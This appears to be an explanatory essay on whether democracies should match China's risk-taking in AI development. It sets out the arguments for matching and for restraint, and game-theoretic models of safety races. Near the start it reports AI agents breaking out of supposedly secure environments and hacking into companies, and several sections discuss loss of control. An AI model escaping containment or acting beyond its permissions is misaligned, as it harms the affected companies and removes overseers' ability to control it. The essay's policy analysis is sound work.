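# Whether democracies should match authoritarian states' risk-taking in AI

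## The question and the two arguments

Governments and AI companies set themselves safety limits. A company may refuse to release a model until outside testers have tried to make it misbehave, and an army may refuse to field a weapon that chooses its own targets. If they believe that a Chinese rival has no such limit and will pull ahead because of it, they have to decide whether to keep their own. *Matching* means dropping the limit, and so accepting a risk they would otherwise refuse, because a rival accepts it or seems likely to. *Restraint* means keeping the limit even though the rival may not have one. The choice arises for military AI and for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Any democracy with an authoritarian competitor could face it, but most writers on the subject have the United States and China in mind.

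The question became urgent in September 2026. Hyams (2026) recounts in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism* that AI agents had broken out of supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on AI companies to slow down. The Speaker of the US House, Mike Johnson, replied that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, and fears of catastrophe pushed AI to the top of the agenda for Donald Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

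### Matching a capability and matching a risk

A country matches a rival's AI capability when it builds systems that can do what the rival's can. It matches the rival's risk-taking when it tolerates as high a chance of an accident. People often confuse the two. Distinguishing them narrows much of the disagreement, because many who want to keep up with China in capability don't want to copy its tolerance for accidents.

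Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race*, thought it worth paying to outpace rivals in the military and intelligence uses of AI, but called the arms-race framing wrong and counterproductive. Two American law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, say that an American lead is worth having and would seek it in chip design, data centres and power generation. They argue that governments should still weigh AI's costs and benefits, as they do for drugs or cars. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, goes further and argues that the United States could slow its most advanced work and still keep its advantage, because that advantage comes from having about nine times China's AI computing power, not from a few months' head start in research.

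However, the distinction holds only as far as a country can gain capability without taking more risk, such as by adding chips, electricity or researchers. How often safety tests would delay a country enough to make it fall behind is an empirical question, but when they would, keeping up means giving up the tests, and anyone who insists on parity has to accept the risk.

### The argument for matching

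Officials who favour matching mostly state it in a sentence. Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of defense, ordered AI into a range of military systems on the ground that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the fit between what an AI system does and what people want from it. Vice President JD Vance has worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Spelled out, the reasoning has four premises:

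1. The rival takes the risk.
2. Taking the risk buys speed.
3. Speed buys a lasting advantage.
4. The rival's victory would be worse than the added risk.

If all four are true, the democracy should drop its limit. Someone can accept this and still be very frightened of AI, because the claim is only that someone will take the risk and that it should be the side with elections and courts.

The premise that the rival takes the risk is a claim about its conduct regarding a particular limit, so the supporting evidence should show Chinese developers or the Chinese military actually operating without that limit. A Chinese laboratory that skips one kind of test may be strict about another, and a Chinese plan to lead the world in AI is weak evidence of how carefully anyone will carry it out. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt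 that China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field.

Skipping a test saves time, but taking more risk speeds up development overall only if the resulting failures don't use up the time saved. Arbel and Tokson expect racing to produce more brittle systems. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues similarly that lower safety thresholds speed up military adoption of general-purpose models but leave the armed forces with less secure systems, which harms the national security that the hurry was meant to protect. The premise therefore needs evidence of how much time the limit takes and how often skipping it leads to an accident, a recall or a breach that causes a longer delay.

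I think the two camps disagree most about whether moving faster leads to a lasting advantage.

The belief behind it grew out of three ideas that, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, became popular in US policy circles after the release of ChatGPT: that artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most mental work) was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got it first would gain a "decisive strategic advantage" and keep it.

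Arbel and Tokson reply that what one AI developer learns leaks to others. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. It said little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1. Rivals can also train on a leading model's answers. Anthropic has documented three Chinese companies using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models for this purpose. Some technological leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, but those leads depend on factories and on know-how that engineers cannot easily write down.

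Arbel and Tokson take one exception seriously, which is AI that improves itself and could compound a small lead into a large one. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and power to let competitors catch up. Rendall and colleagues are less sure, and point out that AI coding agents already do a crucial share of the engineering that produces new AI. The disagreement matters because quite a lot of risk might be justified if a four-month lead decides who controls the technology for good, but it is hard to see what risk would be justified if the rival simply has the same thing four months later.

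The last premise compares the danger that dropping the limit removes with the danger it adds. Let *q* be the amount by which dropping the limit lowers the chance of a Chinese victory, and *V* the harm such a victory would do. Let *r* be the amount by which dropping it raises the chance of a catastrophe, and *C* the harm of that catastrophe. Matching then does more good than harm only if *qV* is greater than *rC*. The left-hand side is *qV* rather than *V* because dropping the limit removes only part of the danger of a Chinese victory.

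Suppose, for illustration, that dropping the limit cuts the chance of a Chinese victory from 30% to 25% and raises the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 7%. Matching is then right only for someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be more than two-fifths as bad as the catastrophe. Rendall and colleagues have in mind a very large *C*, because the catastrophe they consider is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways people can no longer stop or correct. This could threaten human survival. But a reckless rival might well cause the catastrophe anyway, in which case the democracy's caution prevents less and *r* is smaller than it looks. However, *r* also has to include the risk from any extra recklessness that the democracy's move provokes in the rival, which is the subject of the opposing argument.

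### The argument from the self-fulfilling prophecy

The sociologist Robert Merton, who coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy", defined it in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) as a belief, false at first, that leads people to act in ways that make it true. His main example was a sound bank that fails because a rumour of insolvency leads its depositors to withdraw their money. Another was two nations whose representatives think war is inevitable. Each side answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, the stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to bring war about. Afterwards, the person who made the prediction cites the outcome as proof of having been right from the beginning.

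Applied to AI, the argument runs like this:

1. American leaders come to believe that China is racing without limits. The belief is false, or at any rate ahead of the evidence.
2. Acting on it, they loosen a limit of their own.
3. Officials in Beijing see the looser limit but not the motive, and take it for a bid for dominance.
4. They speed up and loosen limits in turn.
5. American leaders see this and conclude that they had read China correctly all along.

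The security dilemma drives the process from the second step to the fourth. In a security dilemma, what one state does to protect itself makes another feel threatened and respond in kind, even if neither is aggressive. The political scientist John Herz named it in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that where no higher authority protects them, groups gather power to be safe from one another, each gain makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst.

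Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that the dilemma is made worse mainly by the fear of being exploited, that is, of holding back while the other side does not. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does. Jervis's example is the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country was secure enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviets built the bomb first. The AI debate involves the same disagreement about how much a country loses by coming second.

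Jervis also quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone, and both building, and in that comparison building looked like the better choice. It left out the case in which neither country builds, and Jervis notes that this strongly biased the analysis. Someone who asks only whether America or China will be first to a dangerous technology also leaves out the case in which neither develops it.

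Charles Glaser explains in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a 1997 article on Jervis's theory, that the dilemma eases when a state can arm for defence in a way that looks different from arming for attack. With AI, the two are hard to distinguish. Rendall and colleagues observe that nobody can count AI as one counts planes or missiles, and a government that shortens its testing to catch up looks, from abroad, much like one that does so to dominate.

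Writers on AI took up the idea before the current generation of models existed. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) separated the risks of an actual race from the risks of talking as though there were one, and listed corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict among the dangers. In *Killer Apps* (2019), published in Foreign Affairs, the defence analyst Paul Scharre argued that the real danger for each country is a perception of a race that prompts everyone to rush out unsafe systems, rather than falling behind. Scharre saw no need to fear a robot uprising, and his argument requires only ordinary accidents, not loss of control. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he added that military competition in AI did not meet the formal definition of an arms race, but that belief in a race could still lead states to cut corners on testing.

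If the argument is right, the result is a race to the bottom, in which each competitor lowers its safety standard because the others lower theirs, until all are worse off. A race to the bottom can also start without anyone being mistaken. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) describes actors who rush to deploy a risky technology because they know that a competitor may otherwise get the benefits of going first, and they may be right about that. A self-fulfilling prophecy, by contrast, requires a belief that was wrong, or at least that believing something else could have led to a different outcome.

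### What the evidence has to show

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, turns that last condition into a test of whether the outcome would have changed if the people who held the belief had held a different one and acted on it. If so, the belief helped to create the reality. If not, the belief was simply correct. For AI, the test is whether Chinese developers and officials would have been more careful had Washington kept its limits. They may have their own reasons for hurrying, such as competition at home, in which case American restraint would not have slowed them. The prophecy argument therefore needs evidence that one state's move caused the other's. Two countries speeding up at the same time is not enough, since both arguments predict that.

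Biggs also gives a reason to doubt that such prophecies are common. Runs forced sound American banks to suspend withdrawals, but there is little evidence that they often caused solvent banks to fail. Studies of the 1930s, including the Chicago panic of 1932 in which Merton set the parable, found that the banks that failed had been weaker beforehand. Sound banks survived because large depositors, who knew more about their finances, continued to trust them. Such prophecies can therefore be plausible but rare, and good information about the other side may help keep them rare.

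The conditions that Biggs thinks favour a self-fulfilling prophecy fit AI uncomfortably well. One is that a mistake in one direction does far more harm than a mistake in the other, and that delay is harmful. A depositor who hears a rumour that a bank is failing loses little by withdrawing and could lose everything by staying. Anyone who accepts that losing an AI race is permanent is in much the same position, and will sensibly act on weak evidence. Another condition is that somebody gains from spreading the belief. Arbel and Tokson note that a race gives laboratories a convenient excuse for neglecting safety.

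Advocates of restraint also cannot assume that a rival will read restraint as they intend it. When Amodei proposed slowing down, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times published *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in which Chinese experts described the call to slow down and the refusal to do so as two versions of one effort to contain China. The views of experts chosen by a state newspaper are poor evidence of what the leadership thinks. But if Beijing does see both positions as containment, keeping a limit will reassure it less than proponents of the prophecy argument expect.

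Refuting one of the two arguments doesn't establish the other. China might be racing for reasons of its own, not because of a self-fulfilling prophecy, and matching its risk-taking might still be a mistake because the resulting lead is lost within months. The belief that China is racing might also have begun as an error and since come true. A government would then face a real competitor, and advocates of restraint would have to show either that the process can be reversed or that the limit is worth keeping anyway. Merton thought that such a cycle breaks only when people give up the belief that started it, and warned that neither goodwill nor an education campaign would be enough to make them do so.

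## Models of how competition lowers safety

Competition could lead careful developers to neglect safety even if none of them misjudges the others. Game theorists have tried to calculate how much safety each competitor would give up. Most of their models are based on two premises of the argument for matching, that taking risks speeds up development and that faster development leads to victory.

### A race scored by capability minus safety

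Several later authors build on the model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016), in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first. That team's AI works with probability equal to the team's own *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

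A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In terms of the earlier inequality, *e* is *V* divided by *C*, the harm of the rival's victory as a share of the harm of the catastrophe. The other important number is μ, which reflects how much teams differ in ability. If μ is large, the differences are usually too big for corner-cutting to make up. If μ is close to 0, the most reckless team wins.

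Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when researchers knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams then face the same problem, choose the same safety level *s* and have the same chance of winning, 1/*n*. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

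- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*. The gain is therefore ε*se*/μ.
- If it wins, its AI is more likely by ε to cause a disaster. It wins with probability 1/*n*, so the loss is ε/*n*.

Teams stop cutting safety when the benefit of a further small cut equals the expected harm to the team, which happens at *s* = μ/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams. (If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.) With two teams, μ = 1.5 and *e* = 1, safety is 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25%. With five teams, the chance is 70%. The risk rises because a team's own recklessness harms it only if it wins, which is less likely with more teams, while the advantage from a small cut stays the same.

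### What keeping the limit costs in this model

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the equilibrium gradually, each cutting safety a little in response to the others. In the two-team example, a team whose rival is at complete safety does best by cutting its own safety to about 0.90. The rival's best reply is about 0.84, and the replies continue downwards until both teams are at 0.75. By then each team's expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.375, and neither has gained on the other because they have cut safety equally.

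Small cuts start the decline in safety. If the teams could choose only between safety levels of 1 and 0.75, a team facing a fully careful rival would get a payoff of 0.5 by staying careful and 0.49 by cutting, so it would stay careful. It would cut only if it expected the rival to cut. This is a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers restraint if it expects restraint and racing if it expects racing. On these numbers, a limit that a developer can only keep or break is easier to sustain than one it can relax by small amounts.

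The same example can test the argument for matching. Suppose the rival's safety level is fixed at 0.75. A team that matches it wins half the time, and the chance of disaster is 25%. A team that stays at complete safety wins only 35% of the time, but the chance of disaster falls to 16% because the careful team sometimes wins. Matching is the better of these two choices only if *e* is above about 0.76, which means thinking the rival's victory more than three-quarters as bad as the disaster.

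However, that threshold depends heavily on μ. If μ is 1 and the rival is at 0.5, matching beats complete safety whenever *e* is above one-third. Someone who believes that recklessness matters much more than skill can therefore justify matching with much less fear of the rival.

### What the competitors know about each other

When each team knows its own capability but not the others', weak teams cut corners on safety, while strong teams have less need to. With two teams and *e* = 1, a team's safety level is half its capability, capped at 1. The disaster risk comes from races in which both teams are weak.

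When everyone knows everything, the race comes down to the top two teams. Call the difference between their capabilities Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can draw level only by choosing *s* − Δ. Overtaking the leader is then worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, which is the chance that its own less careful AI works. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower is indifferent when

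*s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*), which gives *s* = Δ/*e*.

If the leader were any more careful, the follower would gain by overtaking it. A leader with a Δ of 0.3 can therefore maintain a safety level of only 0.3 if *e* is 1, but 0.6 if *e* is 0.5, and complete safety if *e* is 0.3 or less.

Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but only the follower's enters this calculation. The more the follower fears losing, the less careful the leader can be. If the United States is ahead, China's fear of an American victory limits American caution, while American fear of a Chinese victory has no effect. An American policy that doubled the lead, Δ, but also doubled China's fear would not increase safety.

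The formulas give these chances of disaster for a race between two teams:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1.5, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| μ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, risk is lowest when teams know nothing about their own or others' positions, because a team then has no reason to think itself desperate. This result surprised Armstrong and colleagues. When μ is 1, halving enmity eliminates the risk if teams know nothing, but leaves considerable risk if they know where they stand. More knowledge does not always add risk, however. As the paper mentions and the last row shows, when enmity and μ are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's position than to know only their own.

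In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a two-country version. They define decisiveness as how much a small advantage in performance raises the chance of victory. If decisiveness is very low, performance barely affects who wins, so there is little point in cutting corners. As decisiveness grows without limit, their model reduces to the earlier one, and the leader's safety is again Δ/*e*.

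Risk usually rises with decisiveness, the extent to which a small lead determines who wins. When decisiveness is low, open knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy, because countries that see a wide gap stop competing. Openness is more dangerous than secrecy when decisiveness is high, because countries that see they are close cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that hype about rapid and certain progress can add to the risk if it is wrong, since it makes a race look more decisive than it is. Much therefore depends on whether a few months' advantage in AI decides anything.

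They also consider a race between a democracy and an autocracy. They assume that democracies mind disasters more, by analogy with the greater care democracies take to avoid casualties in war. The democracy then chooses less safety than it would against another democracy. This result predicts what a self-interested country would do, so it doesn't establish that democracies should match autocracies' risk-taking. In the same result, the overall danger rises when autocracies join the race.

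### Whose recklessness sets the danger

In the unilateral example above, restraint helped because a careful winner kept the reckless team from building anything. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) models a competition in which a careful player cannot do this. Each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but past an unknown threshold it destroys everyone. The model is motivated by the fear among Manhattan Project physicists that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, regardless of who built it.

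A player who is stricter than the loosest one then makes nobody safer and only lowers its own chance of winning, so it does better to loosen its standards to match. In equilibrium, every player is therefore equally loose, even if some want to win much less than others, and how loose they are depends only on the player who wants to win most. This is the cleanest formal case for matching that I know of, because the added risk *r* in the inequality is zero as long as a player is no more reckless than its rival.

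This result depends on all the players sharing a single danger threshold. If each reckless developer instead creates a separate chance of an accident, a second one adds to the danger, and *r* is no longer zero. Loss of control may involve both kinds of danger. A flaw common to every advanced system would be a shared danger, like the burning atmosphere, whereas a laboratory's failure to contain one particular model would be a separate accident. Emery-Xu and colleagues model a case between the two, in which the loser's precautions also count towards safety. Both countries then take less care, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions.

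Polborn gives an example in which winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding catastrophe. With two players and a contest that moderately favours the stronger, the chance of catastrophe is about 7%. If the contest is ten times as responsive to strength, the chance rises to 42%. Players who care far more about avoiding catastrophe than about winning can therefore still take large risks when a slight advantage decides the contest. These figures are for the best equilibrium, but complete recklessness is always an equilibrium too, since nobody gains by being careful alone.

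More competitors make the race in Polborn's model safer, the opposite of their effect in the formula μ/(*en*). With five players, the two figures fall to about 4% and 32%. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's safety cuts harm it only if it wins, so more rivals reduce the harm it can expect from cutting. In Polborn's model, a player who loosens safety more than the others is in greater danger whoever wins, and more rivals reduce the gain it can expect from loosening. A contest between two powers, such as the United States and China, is therefore the worst case in Polborn's model.

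A year later, Polborn reached a different result with a different set-up. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) gave each firm limited resources to divide between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, which makes a catastrophe more likely. Above a critical market size, firms race even though building the technology has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains, in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

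One result of the same model favours restraint. If one firm can credibly commit to going slower and spending more on safety, its rivals slow down too, and all the firms can end up better off. However, the model is about firms. A government can regulate firms, but it is not obvious what would play that role between two states.

### When a wider lead or safer technology raises the risk

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when all capabilities are known, the danger falls steadily as the leader's advantage grows. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that it can also rise. Its model adds time, with two states learning about a technology in stages. At each moment, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The closer a version is to the limit of the state's knowledge, the more dangerous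 it is. The danger disappears at the final stage of knowledge, which gives states a reason to wait.

A laggard that is only mildly hostile, or too far behind to have much chance of winning, waits to deploy its technology. In that case, a wide gap is safer than a close race. But a very hostile laggard whose inferior technology might still win will deploy it at once, since it expects to lose otherwise. If it caught up, it could get the same performance from a version it understood better, so closing the gap would reduce the danger. American efforts to hold China back could therefore make the race safer if they left China out of contention, but more dangerous if they left it very hostile and just behind. Stafford and colleagues warn against reading this as advice to manage the gap, and suggest that reducing hostility may work better.

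Their model also gives the leader a reason to take risks other than wanting to win. If the laggard is about to endanger everyone, the leader may deploy early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. Advocates of matching who say that someone will take the risk anyway make a similar argument. This reason does not apply if an accident would mainly harm the state that caused it, as is the case with many military failures.

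Better safety knowledge can also make disaster more likely. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is a stage ahead. If each attempt to deploy the most powerful version carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster, both states always deploy it. If the chance is above about 20%, there is an equilibrium in which both hold off while the gap lasts and deploy only a weaker version if the laggard catches up. Research that cut the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the chance that the race ended in disaster. A much larger cut would lower that chance, as would any cut if the states were already deploying their most powerful versions, which they tend to do when enmity is high.

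*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) reaches a similar result from quite different foundations. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which developers tend to copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating an equilibrium. A careless developer works *v* times as fast as a careful one, but with probability *p* suffers a setback that wipes out its winnings. Two thresholds matter in a short race for a very large prize.

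Developers as a group do better by being careful if *p* is above 1 − 1/*v*, because the speed gained by carelessness no longer makes up for the winnings lost. But careful behaviour spreads only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*v*). The 3 comes from how the prize is divided. A careless developer takes the whole prize against a careful one and half against another careless one. A careful developer gets nothing against a careless one and half against another careful one, so its total is a third as large. If carelessness makes development one and a half times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, carelessness takes over even though everyone would be better off if all were careful.

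Suppose safety research reduces the chance of a setback from 80% to 60%, and developers who had been careful turn careless as a result. Their own risk rises from zero to 60%. When the chance of a setback is below 33%, Han and colleagues think safety rules would do harm, because developers gain more from speed than they lose in setbacks. They found the same pattern when developers shared the losses from a setback, but neither version of the model counts harm to people outside the race, which a government setting rules for frontier AI would have to consider.

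They also included developers who start out careful and then copy whatever their rival did last. This strategy falls between matching and restraint, because the developer keeps to the limit until the rival breaks it. In a short race it makes no difference to the outcome, presumably because the careless developer wins before anyone can respond. In a long race, where the gains along the way outweigh the final prize, careful developers and copiers outdo careless ones even at moderate levels of risk. Reciprocity is therefore much more useful to someone who expects decades of competition than to someone who expects a sudden finish.

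### What the models assume

Nearly all of these results depend on a tradeoff between speed and safety that the modellers assumed. They assumed either that each unit of safety takes a unit off a team's score or that carelessness multiplies the team's speed by *v*. If failures lose a team more time than carelessness saves, *v* is below 1 and the pressure to cut corners goes away, but the equations cannot establish whether failures do lose that much time.

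The models also contain no estimates of how hostile Washington and Beijing are to each other or how much skill matters relative to recklessness in building AI, and Emery-Xu and colleagues say that decisiveness is hard to quantify. Their historical examples illustrate the mechanism but don't test it. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), who had people play a race game of this kind for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, write that direct empirical evidence is still limited. A disaster risk of 25% or 42% is therefore a result of the numbers chosen for the model, not a forecast.

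The direction of an effect is more useful than its size, but even the direction can differ between models. Adding competitors or widening the gap between them raises the danger in some models and lowers it in others. Enmity has a more consistent effect: in the models that include it, raising it never makes the race safer. The same is true of Polborn's measure of how much the keenest player wants to win. This counts against any policy of matching that makes the rival more afraid of losing.

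The models also treat each country as a single player that knows the structure of the game. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that both sides know how decisive the race is. They point out that without this knowledge, a state might cut corners on safety because it thought its rival believed the race was decisive, even if the state itself did not.

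## Models of how expecting a race can cause one

Expecting a race can cause one if each country would hold back when it felt sure that the other would, because expectations then decide the outcome. If each would race anyway, both race whatever they expect, so the expectation isn't what causes the race.

### A worked example

Suppose two countries choose once, at the same moment, between restraint and racing. Each of them gets:

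- 4 if both hold back
- 3 if it races while the other holds back
- 2 if both race
- 0 if it holds back while the other races

Racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint here, perhaps because the racer takes on a risk of disaster that outweighs the benefit of coming first. This makes the game a trust dilemma. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is better only if *p* is above two-thirds.

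If Washington and Beijing both have these payoffs, and each thinks the other is 60% likely to hold back, racing is worth 2.6 to each and restraint 2.4. Both therefore race, and each gets 2 instead of the 4 it would have got if both had held back. If both had put the chance at 70%, restraint would have been worth 2.8 and racing 2.7, so neither would have raced. This case passes Biggs's test for a self-fulfilling prophecy, because a different belief would have led to a different outcome.

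If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is better by 1 if the rival holds back and by 2 if the rival races, so it is the better choice at every value of *p*. In a single play of this game, Beijing would race even if it were certain of American restraint, so reassurance would not change its choice. An American official who predicted this would be correct.

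A trust dilemma differs from a prisoner's dilemma only in that each country prefers mutual restraint to racing alone. The payoff for being left behind doesn't change which game it is, but it affects how much countries must trust each other to hold back. If being left behind is worth −4 instead of 0, a country in a trust dilemma must be 86% sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If it is worth 1, 50% is enough, which fits Jervis's point that states need less trust to cooperate when they can survive being cheated. A politician who warns that Americans will be enslaved if they lose therefore makes a trust dilemma more likely to end in a race, without turning it into a prisoner's dilemma.

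### When there is time to respond

AI development takes years, so a country can respond to what its rival did last year. Suppose the earlier prisoner's dilemma payoffs apply in every round, and both countries hold back until one of them races, after which both race for good. The first to race gains 1 at once (5 instead of 4) and loses 2 in every later round (2 instead of 4). Restraint can hold if each country values a payoff in the next round at one-third or more of the same payoff now, a fraction called the discount factor.

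A country's best choice then depends again on what it expects its rival to do, because both countries racing in every round is also stable. If the discount factor is 0.5, a country should start with restraint only if it thinks the rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. If the discount factor is 0.9, a likelihood of about 11% is enough, because a country that wrongly trusts its rival has one bad round out of many.

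However, this requires each side to notice cheating quickly. If noticing takes three rounds, the discount factor must be at least 0.69 instead of 0.33. It also requires that a country that falls behind in one round can recover in the next, which people who expect a permanent winner deny.

### RAND's two-country model

Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, an American research organisation, apply this reasoning to AI in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). In their model, two countries each choose whether to keep to a baseline pace or to accelerate and put less effort into reducing risk. One of them is certain to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). The country that develops it first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other is first with probability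 *x*, which is below one-half. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control or war.

Accelerating against a restrained rival raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, which is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If that gain is greater than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game has two stable outcomes, one where both countries keep to the baseline and one where both accelerate.

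For example, let *A* be 10, *B* be 2 and *x* be 0.25, so that the gain from accelerating is 2. If *c* is 1, each country accelerates whatever it expects the other to do. If *c* is 3, a country gets 6 if both show restraint, 5 if it accelerates alone, 3 if both accelerate and 1 if it is left behind.

The payoffs also determine how confident a country has to be that the other will hold back. If *g* is the gain from accelerating, restraint is the better choice only when *p* is above *g*/*c*, which is two-thirds when *c* is 3. If the danger is only slightly greater than the gain, each country has to be almost certain that the other will hold back. An even chance is enough only if the danger is more than twice the gain.

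Abraham and colleagues assume that a single accelerating country brings the whole cost *c*. A country whose rival is already accelerating therefore adds no danger by joining in, and always does better if it does. Polborn's case for matching depended on a similar assumption. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two racers might be more dangerous than one. If the second racer added more than *g* to the cost, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival was certain to race.

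In the repeated version, AGI may arrive in any round, and the game ends when it does. Until then, both countries earn returns from ordinary progress in AI. Mutual restraint is easier to sustain if it raises those returns, if the advantage of being first is small, and if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round.

The countries can also agree to accelerate permanently once either cheats. If the returns before AGI arrives are the same at either pace, the RAND formula implies that restraint can hold as long as the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below *c*/*g*. With *g* at 2 and *c* at 1, which make a single round a prisoner's dilemma, that chance has to be below one-half. If a round is the time it takes to notice cheating, a government that thinks AGI will probably arrive before it could notice has no reason to hold back.

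Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their model simplifies reality. Both countries have the same information, view of the risks and stakes. Accelerating always improves a country's chance of being first, whereas in reality haste might cause small accidents and a public backlash that stalls development. A country that comes second might also benefit from the leader's work. They conclude that incentives will favour acceleration until countries can coordinate around risks that both recognise.

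A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), reaches more pessimistic results. Root starts with a game played once, in which cooperation would produce the most economic growth but the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds existential risks that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control. Since repeated play helps in the earlier RAND paper but not in this one, it isn't enough by itself to secure cooperation. It can fail, for example, if an advantage gained in one round carries over into the next, because the punishment then comes too late.

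### The argument that racing defeats itself

If the race is a trust dilemma, something must make racing unattractive even when the rival holds back. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) try to derive this from what advocates of racing believe. They identify two assumptions behind a race to superintelligence: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. Without arguing that either is true, they argue that anyone who accepts both should expect war, loss of control and damage to democracy from a race.

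The argument about war starts from nuclear deterrence, in which a nuclear power is safe because it can retaliate after an attack. A decisive military advantage would have to include the ability to prevent that retaliation, so an American project to gain one would threaten the survival of China and Russia. They would have reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the conflict limited.

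Katzke and Futerman see three ways in which the United States might avoid this, and doubt all of them:

- Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence means. But then they aren't racing, and the United States has no need to race either.
- It might keep the project secret, which is unlikely given the buildings, electricity and people involved.
- Its rivals might expect to win. But then the race is close, and the leader has no time to spare for safety.

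If rivals can steal the research, the United States gains no lasting lead, and if they can't, they have more reason to attack.

A threat of preventive war can turn the prisoner's dilemma above into a trust dilemma. Racing alone was worth 5 in that game, but suppose the restrained rival might respond with an attack that left the racer with only 1. If the chance of an attack is above one in four, racing alone is worth less on average than the 4 from mutual restraint.

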